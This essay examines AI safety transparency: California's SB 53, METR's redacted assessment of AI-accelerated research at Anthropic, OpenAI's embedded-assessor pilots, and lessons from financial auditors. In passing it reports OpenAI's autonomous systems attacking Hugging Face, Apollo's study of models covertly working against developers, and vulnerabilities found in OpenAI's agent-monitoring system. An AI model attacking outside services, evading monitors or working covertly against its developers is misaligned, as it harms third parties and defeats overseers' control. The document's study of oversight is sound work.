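SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because a false claim can bring a fine, a company's claims are somewhat better evidence than they would otherwise be. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but a public finding that it had lied could cost it far more. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they are more likely than readers to know whether a published claim is true.

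The laws are less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would probably not qualify. The law excludes models trained with 10²⁶ or fewer arithmetic operations, however capable they are. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports go to the state instead of the public.

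Regulators and researchers will get the most from these documents. They can compare companies' frameworks, notice when a company weakens its own, and ask why it released a model that had crossed one of its thresholds. But the documents are still mostly companies' accounts of their own tests. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

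## Outside assessors with access inside AI companies

A company's account of its own safety is easier to believe if somebody else has checked it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access to its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace.

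Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore shows this information to specialists, who publish their conclusions. It can redact confidential information from METR's reports but can't veto them. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication.

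A member of the public who reads METR's reports has to judge METR rather than the AI system, which she couldn't judge anyway.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build their successors, the company could advance faster than its safety work or any regulator can follow.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model became available to most employees, which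 can be long before the public hears of it. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of this work took place before the October announcement, so it isn't a full test of the new access.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks:

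acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). For example, a hypothetical company that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19 has an acceleration of 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the company's normal pace was 13, the figure is only about 1.5. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

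METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Staff were far more enthusiastic in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run.

### How this differed from the company's own report

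In August, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version of the report, which METR also read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

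The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would hardly guess from it how close the company was to the line or how unsure it was of which side it was on. The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats such a speed-up as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

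METR's headline figure of two doesn't by itself contradict the August report, because the two documents use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the past. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI's contribution is then a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. METR's criticism is more persuasive when it relies on the private report's figures than on its own headline figure.

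### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

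The reader therefore has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The reader also has to assume that Anthropic didn't hold back something that would have changed the answer.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. The argument is serious because spreading such methods could increase the risk METR was investigating. But it would also justify hiding almost anything useful about the subject, and outsiders can't tell how much of what Anthropic removed needed to be hidden.

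Giving assessors more access can leave the public with less of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company redacted nothing from their review. The November team saw far more, including a lot that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) add further details.

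| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
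| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. It can also ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions.

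Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but perhaps not what.

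The more serious restriction is on Transluce, which can't tell the public about a danger it finds only in an unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Its example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Apollo thinks tests of a finished model could not have caught this. Transluce will, however, give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's managers will see it.

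Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It has agreed with OpenAI to plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

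### How to judge an assessor

An assessor's approval is worth something only if the assessor would probably have withheld it from a company that didn't deserve it. Suppose 20 of 100 safety claims are false. A strict assessor who approves 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones will approve 76 true claims and 2 false ones, so fewer than 3% of the approved claims are false. A friendly assessor who approves 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones will approve 76 true claims and 18 false ones. About 19% of the approved claims are then false, barely less than the 20% before the assessment.

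The two assessors' reports could look identical to a reader, so she needs other signs of which kind she is dealing with.

| What she could look for | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic invited METR, and some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies | OpenAI selected all four and must approve Transluce's staff |
| Funding | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI |
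| Access | Much like an employee's, for six people | Limited to agreed subjects and materials |
| Freedom to publish | No veto, but heavy redaction in November | Redaction, and for Transluce nothing on internal-only models |
| A record | Several published disagreements with Anthropic | The pilots are too new to have one |

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have to step aside. METR also depends on Anthropic for its access, which Gyges says the company can revoke.

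METR's finances are more reassuring. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably survive a quarrel with Anthropic, but it would lose the access that made its November findings possible. Stricter rules on personal ties would help, but few people have the skills for this work, and many of them know one another.

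Goodfire's financial relationship with OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in its favour, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and don't amount to an independent verdict on OpenAI.

METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In October, as part of METR's work at OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

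It is harder to establish that an assessor is usually right. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so the filing supports METR less than it seems to. A year without a catastrophe would not prove that METR was right to call the risk low either, since a reckless company might also avoid one for a year.

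Published evidence would help even readers who can't follow it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones only if they see the evidence and methods. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders should have to trust evaluators' honesty but, as far as possible, not their judgment. METR's November assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short of this standard.

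A second assessor could make up for some of this by reading the redacted evidence and publishing whether it reached the same conclusion. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in credit scoring, requiring companies to show them to an authority or a court. A second assessment would work better if Anthropic didn't choose the assessor. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

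### Lessons from auditors and bank examiners

Investors have relied on assessors for much longer. A listed company pays an auditor to check its accounts, and shareholders, who can't inspect the books themselves, rely on the auditor's opinion. Auditors can fail badly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while Enron paid it more for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed in 2001, US law barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring them, and created a body to inspect their work. Failures continued elsewhere. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

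Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to compare embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors act for the state. A bank can't choose or dismiss them, and they can demand records and order changes. METR has neither power at Anthropic. It does publish its findings, whereas bank supervisors keep most of theirs confidential.

Even legal powers don't help if supervisors are slow to use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

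Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement starts in 2028, after which these companies will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite assessors. How much the public gains will depend on who selects and pays the auditors, how much the auditors may publish, and whether anyone inspects their work, as US law has required for financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

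AI auditors will also lack an agreed set of rules to check a company's claims against, which financial auditors have. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own safety framework without being able to tell the public whether the framework was good enough.
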